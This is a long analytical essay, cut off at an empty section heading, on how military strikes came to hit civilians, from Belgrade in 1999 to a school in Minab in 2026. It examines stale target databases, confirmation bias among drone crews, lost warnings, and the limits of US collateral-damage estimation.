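These officials were explaining a disaster their own side had caused, and China rejected their account. The British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken later claimed that the bombing had been deliberate. But officials admitted serious failures at several agencies, and the House committee itself interviewed the officer who had doubts and the people he had phoned. Its chairman said the calls looked like simple miscommunication.

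Hamre told Congress that NATO had struck more than 900 targets and that the embassy was the only one misidentified during target development. The true number could be higher, because investigators had not yet explained 14 of the 30 known cases of unintended damage, and a bomb on the wrong office building would have attracted less attention than one on an embassy. Most locations were probably right, which seems to have made reviewers less careful. Pickering said that after so many correct locations, everyone involved had come to trust the procedures for finding and checking them.

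After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States promised to fix its databases. In its annual report for that year, the US Intelligence Community called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping them current.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school happened on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Bombs were already falling on Tehran, and teachers had phoned parents to collect their children.

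Estimates of the number killed range from 157 to 182. The best documented estimate comes from the monitoring group Airwars, which puts the total between 157 and 168. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, the news agency AP reported. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the highest figure, which matches an Iranian count of 168 children and 14 adults. But AP reports 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed, so the higher figure may count some of the adults twice.

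Officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times (2026) said a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump has not accepted this finding. Members of Congress quoted in Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said a general from outside US Central Command submitted a version of the full investigation in April. Senators from both parties have pressed for the findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the November 3 elections.

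The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but satellite photographs show its separation from the base. The New York Times found that Iran had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers near it and opened three public entrances. Someone had also painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dated the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

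The Minab site's record was in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The database holds thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry up to date. For the Minab site, that agency was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Post. The building was labeled a military target when the DIA passed information on it to Central Command, people who had heard the preliminary findings told the Times.

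The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. A more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

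In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to MIDB, and the information never reached commanders. A US official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier but that target developers did not know. The 1997 report with the Chinese embassy's address also never reached commanders.

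Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that it "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. The imagery was reportedly seven years old when the war began, but its age can't fully explain the mistake, because the walls, entrances and play area were all visible before 2019. Reviewers with a photograph from that year could have seen them, though they would have had to look for changes instead of just confirming that the building was still there.

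It isn't clear how the building was listed in the target file. One of the Washington Post's anonymous sources said officials had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. A second said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether the military had aimed at the wrong place or mistaken the school for the depot.

It is not publicly known whether anyone requested the optional target vetting for Minab. The Decoder reported that one former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. But three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because the operation was so fast and large. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks.

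There were also too few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, an early AI program, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. But he saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

Human Rights Watch (2026) says the legal duty to verify targets applied to this conflict as customary law. Looking at a recent photograph of one building that had been in the same place for years was surely feasible. The military's better argument would be that it had too few analysts to check thousands of buildings. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they had some control over how much time the analysts had.

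In July, CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said that commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school in Minab. The warnings included alerts in the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

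If the sources are right, commanders knew they were taking a risk. But the reported warnings were about the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school. If a large share of the files carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to tell which files were dangerous, and clearing every flagged file would have meant delaying or shrinking the opening attack.

Two other safeguards had weakened. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then down from ten people to one, checked the Minab site before the strike. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's September account in Russian. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told AP on the record that cuts there had also ended its work on updating no-strike lists, and that staff already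 knew the list was out of date. A full team might have caught the error, but the cuts can't have caused it, because the entry had already been wrong for about a decade.

The last checkpoint, identification during the attack, was probably missing. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which has no crew aboard to notice a playground. Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawks hit the school and the area beside it, although AP could not establish how many weapons struck the building.

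The military finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and the findings pointed to American responsibility. Cohen's sources said that as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation had replaced it. The sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. Commanders still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

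### People or software?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in March, reported that the people who had built the target lists were at fault. It relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Officials had also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Many people had at first suspected that AI had chosen the school. Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets.

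The evidence since then supports the main point, because the entry was wrong long before the war and people had missed the changes or failed to pass them on. Albergotti went further and suggested that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That depends on what staff ask the software to do, because a program that reads only the outdated entry will repeat its error. Computer vision tools that could compare old and new satellite images existed, but staff normally used them after a human reviewer had noticed something odd, and apparently nobody had in Minab.

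According to Kalinin's summary of Bloomberg's September account, people involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Earlier reports had missed this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

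Software can weaken a check without making an error if people look less carefully because they think the software is checking for them. Bloomberg's account suggests that this may have happened, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a particular check for that reason. It is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report. Bloomberg described staff who counted on software to warn them, while CNN described commanders who received warnings and went ahead. These may have been different people using different systems. The Pentagon's report could settle the question if it covers what staff saw on their screens and what they believed the software had checked.

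Palantir's answer suggests how stale entries could go unchecked. Central Command's officers are officially responsible for checking the intelligence they receive. But if some of them believed that Maven was doing it, and Palantir had never agreed to that, each side could have assumed that the other was dealing with stale entries.

### Why later approvals could not catch the error

Most people who approve strikes accept the target file's description of the target. If that description is wrong, a lawyer and a commander can both do their jobs well and still approve an attack on a school, because neither is checking what the building is.

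Extra reviews help much less when they share a source. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers would notice nine out of ten wrong locations. If they work from separate information and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one error in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all consult the same database, an error in it can mislead all three. In the worst case, one error in ten still gets through, and the second and third reviews only make people more confident without catching any more errors. The reviews in Belgrade were close to this worst case.

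Senior review doesn't solve this either, because files get shorter and sound more certain as they move up. The officer who drew lines across a map presumably knew that the result was an estimate, but by the time the folder reached the Pentagon, the estimate had become a set of coordinates. A president or general sees less of the evidence than the analyst did and has less time to question it.

In both cases, the information that could have exposed the mistake was outside the file. A diplomat who had visited the new embassy could have quickly corrected the first mistake, and a recent photograph or an Iranian business directory could have revealed the second. But a reviewer would have had to doubt the file before looking for any of this information.

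Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the Belgrade location if the folder had shown how the analyst found it. That is plausible, and it would make honestly labeling weak evidence an easy and valuable safeguard. Minab is a reason to expect less from such labels. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had been told that their information was old but approved the strikes anyway because they wanted targets for the first day of the war.

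## What happens when observers misread what they see?

A dynamic strike often has no target file. A crew and a few analysts decide from live video and radio messages whether the people below are lawful targets, and a commander acts on what they report. Investigators have examined four strikes in which this process failed badly. The strikes hit three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a car in Kabul in 2021 and an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024.

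The evidence is much better for Uruzgan and Kunduz because the United States released redacted reports that include what the crews said to each other. It classified the Kabul report, and Israel published only a summary of its Gaza inquiry.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Early on February 21, 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were waiting for first light to begin an operation in the village of Khod. Some miles away, a Predator drone was following vehicles that carried more than 30 civilians. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of an essay on the strike, the passengers included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran and families going to see doctors or relatives.

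The people best trained to read the video were several steps removed from the decision to strike. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the Predator drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The drone's crew in Nevada read the messages, and the pilot radioed an air controller in Khod. The controller told the ground force commander, who had the authority to approve a strike.

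The soldiers in Khod already expected an attack. Afghan troops had told them that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and that the vehicles were bringing Taliban reinforcements. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the Predator crew's transcripts and the investigators' interviews to show how the crew handled evidence for and against this belief.

At 5:34 a.m. the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed the report on at once. At 5:36 they reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners should have written "possible child". He then told the controller there were two possible children. He later told investigators that the crew added "possible" to any report they weren't sure of. The screeners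 had seen the children and the crew had not, but the commander took the crew's doubt to be the screeners' own.

The crew kept interpreting what they saw as evidence of an attack. When they saw no weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. At 5:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into a vehicle. A minute later the pilot, who thought he had seen someone thrown into a truck, radioed that the group might be using human shields, without first asking the screeners. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator remarked that this is what the Taliban do.

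Reports became more certain and more alarming as people passed them on. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but after his request went through several headquarters, the helicopter crews who answered it believed that troops were already under fire. Their lieutenant radioed on the way that 35 to 50 Taliban were maneuvering on the troops' positions.

A special operations headquarters in Kandahar had the drone's video on a giant screen. The captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and the senior officers were asleep. He watched and acknowledged messages, but he didn't wake anyone or consult a military lawyer.

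The helicopters attacked shortly before nine, about three hours after the first report of a child. They killed up to 23 people and injured 12. In *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), U.S. Forces-Afghanistan blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate reporting and command posts for failing to tell the commander that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going. General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

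Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, objects that this explanation overlooks what the rules encouraged people to look for. He argues that the Americans had already decided to strike and then worked to meet the conditions for a legal strike: weapons, men of fighting age and movements that looked like an attack. In his view, nobody seriously considered whether the passengers might not be insurgents, though he doesn't accuse the Americans of knowingly targeting civilians.

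The exchanges about children support Holder, because the crew treated each child as a complication for the strike and never as a clue to who was traveling. The official investigators did credit the commander with waiting several hours, but at least some of that time was preparation for an attack, because soon after the first reports of children, the controller told the crew that the commander wanted to bring the vehicles closer and "take out the whole lot of them". Holder studied only one strike and acknowledges that he can't say how common this behavior is.

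### A hospital in Kunduz

By the night of October 2, 2015, American special forces had been fighting the Taliban in Kunduz for days and were holding a police compound there. Afghan troops planned to seize an Afghan intelligence service building about 500 meters away. The Americans asked the crew of an AC-130, a gunship with cannons and several cameras, to watch the building. The crew instead watched and then destroyed a trauma center run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and the toll later rose to 42.

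U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes how a gunship crew attacked a hospital without having received the information that it was protected. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for nearly a year. MSF had sent its coordinates again the week of the strike, and at least 35 people in the military had received them by email. But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without the usual briefing or any charts of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the crew a file that marked the hospital, but the aircraft's data link failed before the file arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had it or tried to reach them by radio.

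The pilot over Kunduz flew a wide orbit to avoid a surface-to-air threat, and the cameras were less accurate from that distance. The coordinates of the Afghan troops' objective led to an empty field. The crew searched nearby for a large compound and found the hospital, 300 meters away. When the navigator asked whether this was the objective, the air controller on the ground took about 15 seconds to say yes. But neither the controller nor the ground force commander could see the objective. They were relying on a description from Afghan troops and didn't tell the crew this. The crew never gave them the coordinates of the compound in view, which would have exposed the mismatch.

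The navigator reported nine men in the compound. The controller replied that the men were hostile because the Taliban held the compound, although the crew had seen nobody do anything threatening.

More than half an hour before the gunship fired, one crew member nearly caught the mistake. The aircraft had moved overhead, where its sensors worked better, and the operator of its TV camera entered the coordinates again. This time they led to a different compound, the real objective. He told the others he wanted to be "100% sure" they had the right place before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged this, and the pilot didn't respond. The navigator then gave the controller the earlier result, that the coordinates led to an open field, and asked for a fuller description.

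The controller's answer reinforced the crew's mistake. It described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. Walled compounds with several buildings are common in Afghan cities, so only the gate could tell the two places apart. The hospital had a covered gate to the north, while the crew saw a vehicle gate only on the south side of the real objective. One crew member later wrote that this had made them completely certain. The camera operator's doubt had prompted a check, but the crew gave more weight to a secondhand description than to coordinates that pointed to another building.

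The orders were confusing too. The controller talked about "softening" the target, and the crew had to ask what that meant. They learned that the commander wanted to destroy anything that might get in the Afghan troops' way. The camera operator called this very vague. The crew never told the commander that the nine men were mostly walking about.

The commander ordered the strike just after two in the morning. He later said he had heard gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective. The convoy was about nine kilometers away and was not under fire. The gunship's crew had been watching it and could have told him this. Even the intended building would have been an unlawful target under that night's rules of engagement, because nobody there had shown hostile intent.

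About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters, but nobody there read them back or plotted them. The first round hit at 2:08. At 2:19 MSF phoned the special operations headquarters to report that its hospital was under attack. Staff asked the crew what they were shooting at and whether they had damaged a compound farther south, apparently thinking the hospital was next to the target. By 2:33 they had realized that the hospital was the target, but they phoned the ground commander instead of ordering the aircraft to stop. The aircraft fired its last round at 2:37, and more than half of the firing came after MSF's first call.

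### A car in Kabul and a convoy in Gaza

On August 29, 2021, an American strike team in Qatar followed a car around Kabul for eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the airport. The team believed the driver worked for the Afghan branch of the Islamic State and was carrying explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity, and the supposed explosives were jugs of water, as Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* recounts. The missile killed him and nine others, including seven children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians.

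Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 22 of them had been directly involved in the strike. He found that those involved had sincerely believed there was a threat. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The public doesn't know whether anyone on the team had doubts.

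On the night of April 1, 2024, an Israeli drone in Gaza hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, one after another within about four minutes, killing all seven aid workers in them. The Israeli military reported four days later that its forces had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were accompanying. When the cars left the warehouse where the trucks had unloaded, an officer wrongly assumed that gunmen were inside the cars. The operators also seem to have mistaken a passenger's bag for a rifle.

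Just Security describes the convoy as visibly marked, but the drone's camera could not pick out the logos on the roofs in the dark. World Central Kitchen had coordinated the trip with the military, but the officers who approved the strike had not read the messages saying that aid workers would leave the warehouse by car. The military concluded that the attack had violated its procedures and dismissed two officers. World Central Kitchen called for an independent investigation, arguing that the military could not credibly investigate itself. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal whom Australia appointed to examine the case, accepted that the military had not knowingly attacked the charity.

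The Gaza strike began with an accurate observation of a gunman, but officers connected him with the wrong vehicle. Lewis and Ilachinski call this misassociation. In Kabul, the team had the right car throughout but misread what its driver was doing.

### How the warnings got lost

In each case, information that pointed to a mistake existed before the strike, though not always in front of someone who understood it.

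| Strike | Contrary sign | Who had it | How long before the first shot | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Children near the vehicles | Screeners in Florida | About three hours | The pilot relayed them as "possible" children |
| Kunduz | The hospital's place on the no-strike list | Several headquarters | Nearly a year | It never reached the crew |
| Kunduz | Coordinates that led to another building | TV camera operator | More than half an hour | The navigator relayed an older result |
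| Kunduz | A convoy far away and not under fire | Gunship crew | About six minutes, when the order came | Nobody corrected the commander |
| Kabul | A child on the video | Apparently nobody on the team noticed | Two minutes | The strike went ahead |
| Gaza | The charity's travel plan | Israeli military | Before the cars left the warehouse | The approving officers had not read it |

Confirmation bias partly explains why observers misread what they see. Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* defines it as the tendency to read all evidence as supporting what one already thinks, even when the evidence is neutral or contradicts it. The Predator crew are the clearest example. They took rifles as a sign of insurgents and the absence of rifles as a sign that insurgents were hiding them, so they could no longer learn anything by looking for rifles.

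But bias can't explain why the camera operator's warning failed in Kunduz. He noticed the problem and said so, but the navigator passed his warning on as a request for a better description, which sounded routine. "The coordinates now lead to a different building" would have been hard for the controller to ignore. The pilot in Uruzgan could also have reported that the screeners saw two children and that the crew did not. The commander would then have known that the observers disagreed and could have asked the screeners to look again.

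The division of labor in Kunduz made it harder to identify the building correctly. The crew could see the building but didn't know what it was, and the commander, who had been told, couldn't see it. Each took the other's confidence as confirmation, much as reviewers before the Belgrade bombing trusted databases that shared the same old address. The controller even used a phrase suggesting that he could see the gunship's video, although he couldn't.

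The missing no-strike data is a more ordinary failure, and probably the easiest to fix. The Kunduz crew still had a working radio, and investigators thought the crew should have used it to ask for a list of protected sites. They also blamed the headquarters for not confirming that its email had arrived. MSF had put two of its own flags on the roof, but the building had no red cross or red crescent, and the investigators thought those symbols might have prevented the attack.

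It was also unclear who should stop a strike. The screeners in Florida had no direct line to the ground commander, and the camera operator in Kunduz could object but needed the pilot to act. The pilot could have refused, and the investigators found that he had a duty to question orders that seemed to go beyond self-defense, but he consented to fire. The headquarters could have ordered a cease-fire as soon as MSF called, but instead it asked questions for 14 minutes.

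In Kunduz, it probably would have helped to let anyone with a serious doubt halt the attack until someone resolved it. The camera operator had a specific reason for doubt, and checking one set of coordinates against a no-strike list takes little time. Under such a rule, troops under fire may have to wait for help, and the special forces in Kunduz had beaten off several assaults that week. But they were not in contact with the enemy when the gunship fired, so a pause that night would have done them almost no harm.

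### Would more time have helped?

Said partly attributed the mistake in Kabul to time pressure. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, he pointed out that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had to decide within hours. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because someone who already knows that a child is in the footage will also find the child much more easily.

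The mistakes happened even after eight hours of watching in Kabul, more than three hours in Uruzgan and 68 minutes in Kunduz. Watching longer helps only if observers see things that would look different if they were wrong. Otherwise it can make them more confident but no more accurate.

A team that misreads neutral acts as suspicious can grow more confident the longer it watches, even if it sees no real evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a car belongs to a bomber, or odds of 1 to 99. Each new observation should multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a bomber is to do the thing as an innocent driver. If both are equally likely to load containers into a car, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same. But if the team treats each such act as twice as likely from a bomber, its estimate rises to about 24 percent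 after five acts (odds of 32 to 99) and about 91 percent after ten (1,024 to 99).

Extra time is more useful when observers use it to get a different kind of information. In Kunduz, the extra minutes let the aircraft move overhead, and the camera operator used the better angle to find the right building. In Kabul, someone might have found out where Ahmadi worked if the team had seriously considered that he was an aid worker while it still had hours left.

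The presence of children in Kabul was a separate problem. According to Said's evidence, a child was in view for only the last two minutes, so a short delay at that point might have helped even if the team had remained wrong about Ahmadi. But the team feared another attack on a crowded airport, and waiting could have been disastrous if the car had held a bomb. Margulies notes that, according to Said, a lack of high-resolution video played a role. Sharper video would have made a child easier to spot, which could have helped the team decide whether to wait, but it wouldn't have shown what was in the jugs.

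### Were these honest mistakes?

The militaries' explanations are similar. U.S. Central Command attributed the Kunduz attack to human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures, and emphasized that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. According to KPBS (2016), the Pentagon argued that the term "war crimes" is normally reserved for intentional acts. MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation, according to the Press Herald. The military disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

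The military's own investigators agreed that nobody knew about the hospital. But they also found that the ground force commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike and calling it self-defense, and that his account of the convoy was implausible. The general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan approved those findings. So the crew hit the wrong building by mistake, but the commander apparently knew he wasn't allowed to order the strike.

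Hathaway and Khan argue that not knowing doesn't settle the legal question either. International courts have been inconsistent, but several have accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, as enough for criminal intent. That standard could cover some strikes that armed forces call accidents. It would be harder to apply to the Kabul strike, where Said found a breakdown involving many people but no criminal negligence by any individual, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

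Said also warned against drawing wider conclusions from Kabul, which he considered a very unusual strike made under great pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, citing signs of deeper problems in how the United States identifies targets from the air. The Intercept (2021) objected that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". The Uruzgan strike eleven years earlier gives the critics some support, because another team had watched civilians for hours and convinced itself it was seeing an attack. Outsiders can't test Said's view properly because the Pentagon released only a single-page fact sheet, as Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* points out.

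In a part of the article she wrote without Khan, Hathaway doubts that more prosecutions would prevent many of these errors, because faulty systems would keep producing them. She would put more emphasis on states' duty to fix those systems. Before the Kunduz attack, planners there did not have to consult the no-strike list when they wrote up an operation. US and NATO headquarters in Afghanistan quickly changed the planning process to include the list, by the end of October 2015. A crew that takes off early without the plan would still need someone to read them the list over the radio.

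## How far do casualty estimates, lawyers and commanders limit harm?

Lawyers, commanders and the staff who estimate civilian harm can make an attack on a real target much less deadly by changing the bomb or the time of the strike. But they usually rely on the target file to tell them what is inside a building, and a commander who calls a strike self-defense can skip most of their checks.

### How the US military estimates civilian harm

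The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of the American method. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a newer edition from July 2024, so some details may have changed. The course qualifies an analyst in five days.

The analyst starts with a radius that combines how far a weapon's blast or fragments can do harm with how far the weapon may miss, then draws this distance around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level of analysis, where tighter limits on the weapon usually shrink the radius.

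| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of precision-guided weapons? | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | How far would a particular warhead and fuze do harm? | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | That warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target |
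| 5 | How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? | That weapon, sometimes only by day or only at night |

At the first three levels, "low" can still mean that an unprotected person standing at the edge of the radius has almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, so the analyst looks at damage to buildings instead.

Some targets need a casualty estimate regardless of what is within the radius. If a building serves both military and civilian purposes, the analyst must go to level 5 and count everyone inside as a civilian, unless intelligence shows otherwise. The analyst must also warn the commander if no photographs are less than 90 days old.

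At level 5, the analyst makes this calculation for each building within the radius:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Staff estimate the number of people from regional tables of typical population density by building type and time of day, or from better local information if they have it. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings and rounds up to a whole number.

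In the invented rocket warehouse example, a 6,000-square-foot sewing workshop stands beside the warehouse, and a 10,000-square-foot apartment building stands a little farther away. The workshop holds ten people per 1,000 square feet by day and nobody at night. The apartments hold two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night.

A large bomb would affect half of the workshop, with a factor of 1, and a fifth of the apartments, with a factor of 0.25. The daytime estimate is 30 casualties in the workshop (3 × 10 × 1) and one in the apartments (2 × 2 × 0.25). At night the workshop is empty and the estimate for the apartments is 2.5, which the analyst rounds up to three. A smaller bomb would affect only a fifth of the workshop, with a factor of 0.25, and would not reach the apartments.

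| Weapon | Estimated casualties by day | Estimated casualties at night |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 31 | 3 |
| Small bomb | 3 | 0 |

The next step is to compare these figures with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a threshold set in the rules of engagement or other orders. An estimate above the cutoff is "high", and the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. The cutoff can differ between wars, so the same attack can be low in one and high in another. With a cutoff of zero, only the small bomb at night counts as low, but with a cutoff of five, so do the large bomb at night and the small bomb by day.

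This calculation doesn't include the rockets in the warehouse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them, but tell commanders to keep the risk in mind. They also exclude weapons that malfunction and passers-by whose presence staff can't predict. If a family had started sleeping in the workshop, the nighttime estimate would still be zero until someone noticed.

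For urgent strikes, an air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a rougher casualty estimate verbally, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode". The Joint Chiefs don't require any estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, including the cannons on a gunship like the one at Kunduz.

The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Theaters can still have their own limits, but Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a cutoff forces officials to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable before they enter a theater. The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes.

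### Hawija and an estimate of zero

In June 2015, the Dutch air force struck a car-bomb factory in Hawija. The strike went badly wrong even though planners had used the method to reduce the expected harm. A Dutch commission of inquiry later reconstructed the decisions (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

American planners first proposed five 500-pound-class bombs, but the estimated civilian casualties exceeded the coalition's cutoff of zero. They switched to one bomb of that class and five lighter ones, which lowered the estimate to one civilian by day (the site's guard) and none at night. Dutch officers then had the attack moved from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when they expected fewer people to be outside. Because the estimate was low, a Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations center in Qatar had the authority to accept the mission.

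The bombs set off a secondary explosion. The coalition later calculated that the site had probably held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives, roughly 20 times the combined weight of the six bombs. The blast destroyed the whole industrial zone and part of the nearest residential neighborhood. The commission put the civilian death toll at 70 or more. PAX, a Dutch peace organization that did its own research in Hawija, puts it at 85 or more in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

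The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) acknowledged that the coalition and the Netherlands had known in advance about the explosives and the risk of a secondary explosion. But the explosion was much larger than the intelligence had suggested, and larger than the American commander had expected from experience. The briefing for the board that validated the target listed about six detections of homemade explosives, each from a few minutes of observation, and gave no quantities. According to documents described by DutchNews.nl (2020), Dutch military chiefs had also heard that the effects could exceed the official estimate, but they went ahead with the strike.

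Planners had also misjudged who was nearby. The CIA had warned of possible harm to an "adjacent residential neighbourhood", but one of the Dutch officers later remembered an industrial area with no homes within a few hundred meters. People did live in the industrial zone as well as work there, and refugees had added to their number. Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), the commission's addendum to its report, repeats its conclusion that the American and Dutch militaries should have known this. The nearest buildings stood only 12 to 15 meters from the target, and planners expected to damage them. An estimate of zero therefore makes sense only if they assumed nobody would be inside at night.

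One member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, suspected during a debate that staff had kept calculating until the estimate reached zero. To some extent the method is supposed to work that way, because analysts try other weapons until they get a low estimate. This protects people when the bomb is the main danger. In Hawija the main danger was the explosives already in the building, so lighter bombs reduced the estimate much more than they reduced the risk.

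The estimate of zero also made the commander's decision look easier than it was. American officers expected the strike to "moderately degrade" the Islamic State's ability to make car bombs for its offensives in that area. Even a moderate gain is enough if nobody expects civilians to die. The commission concluded that the commander had knowingly taken a risk, despite limited intelligence and homes nearby, because car bombs often killed many civilians. Given a range of possible outcomes instead of a single zero, the commander would have had to consider whether destroying the factory was worth dozens of lives, and might still have decided that it was. The Dutch government maintains that the attack was lawful, and the commission left that question to the courts.

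Defense Daily quotes an argument that the United States should recalibrate its process if it systematically underestimates casualties. Recalibrating would help, but analysts can only compare their estimates with casualties that somebody has counted, and the military failed to count many in the war against the Islamic State.

### The house in al-Jadida

The planners of the 2017 strike on two snipers in al-Jadida did not know that families were sheltering in the house or that it contained explosives. According to the US military's investigation, an aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuze, which should have damaged only the upper part of the building, but the house collapsed on the families below.

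The investigators concluded that the bomb had set off more than 1,000 pounds of explosives that the Islamic State had placed in the house. Some residents disputed this, and if they were right, the planners had badly underestimated what the bomb would do to the house. Either way, the planners had not counted the families inside. Cloud had kept drones from watching the area properly for about two days, so nobody had seen people going in.

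The planners had already taken some of the method's recommended precautions by choosing a precise weapon and a delayed fuze. They might have used an even smaller weapon against two snipers, but they had little reason to because the estimate left out more than a hundred people.

### What lawyers can and cannot do

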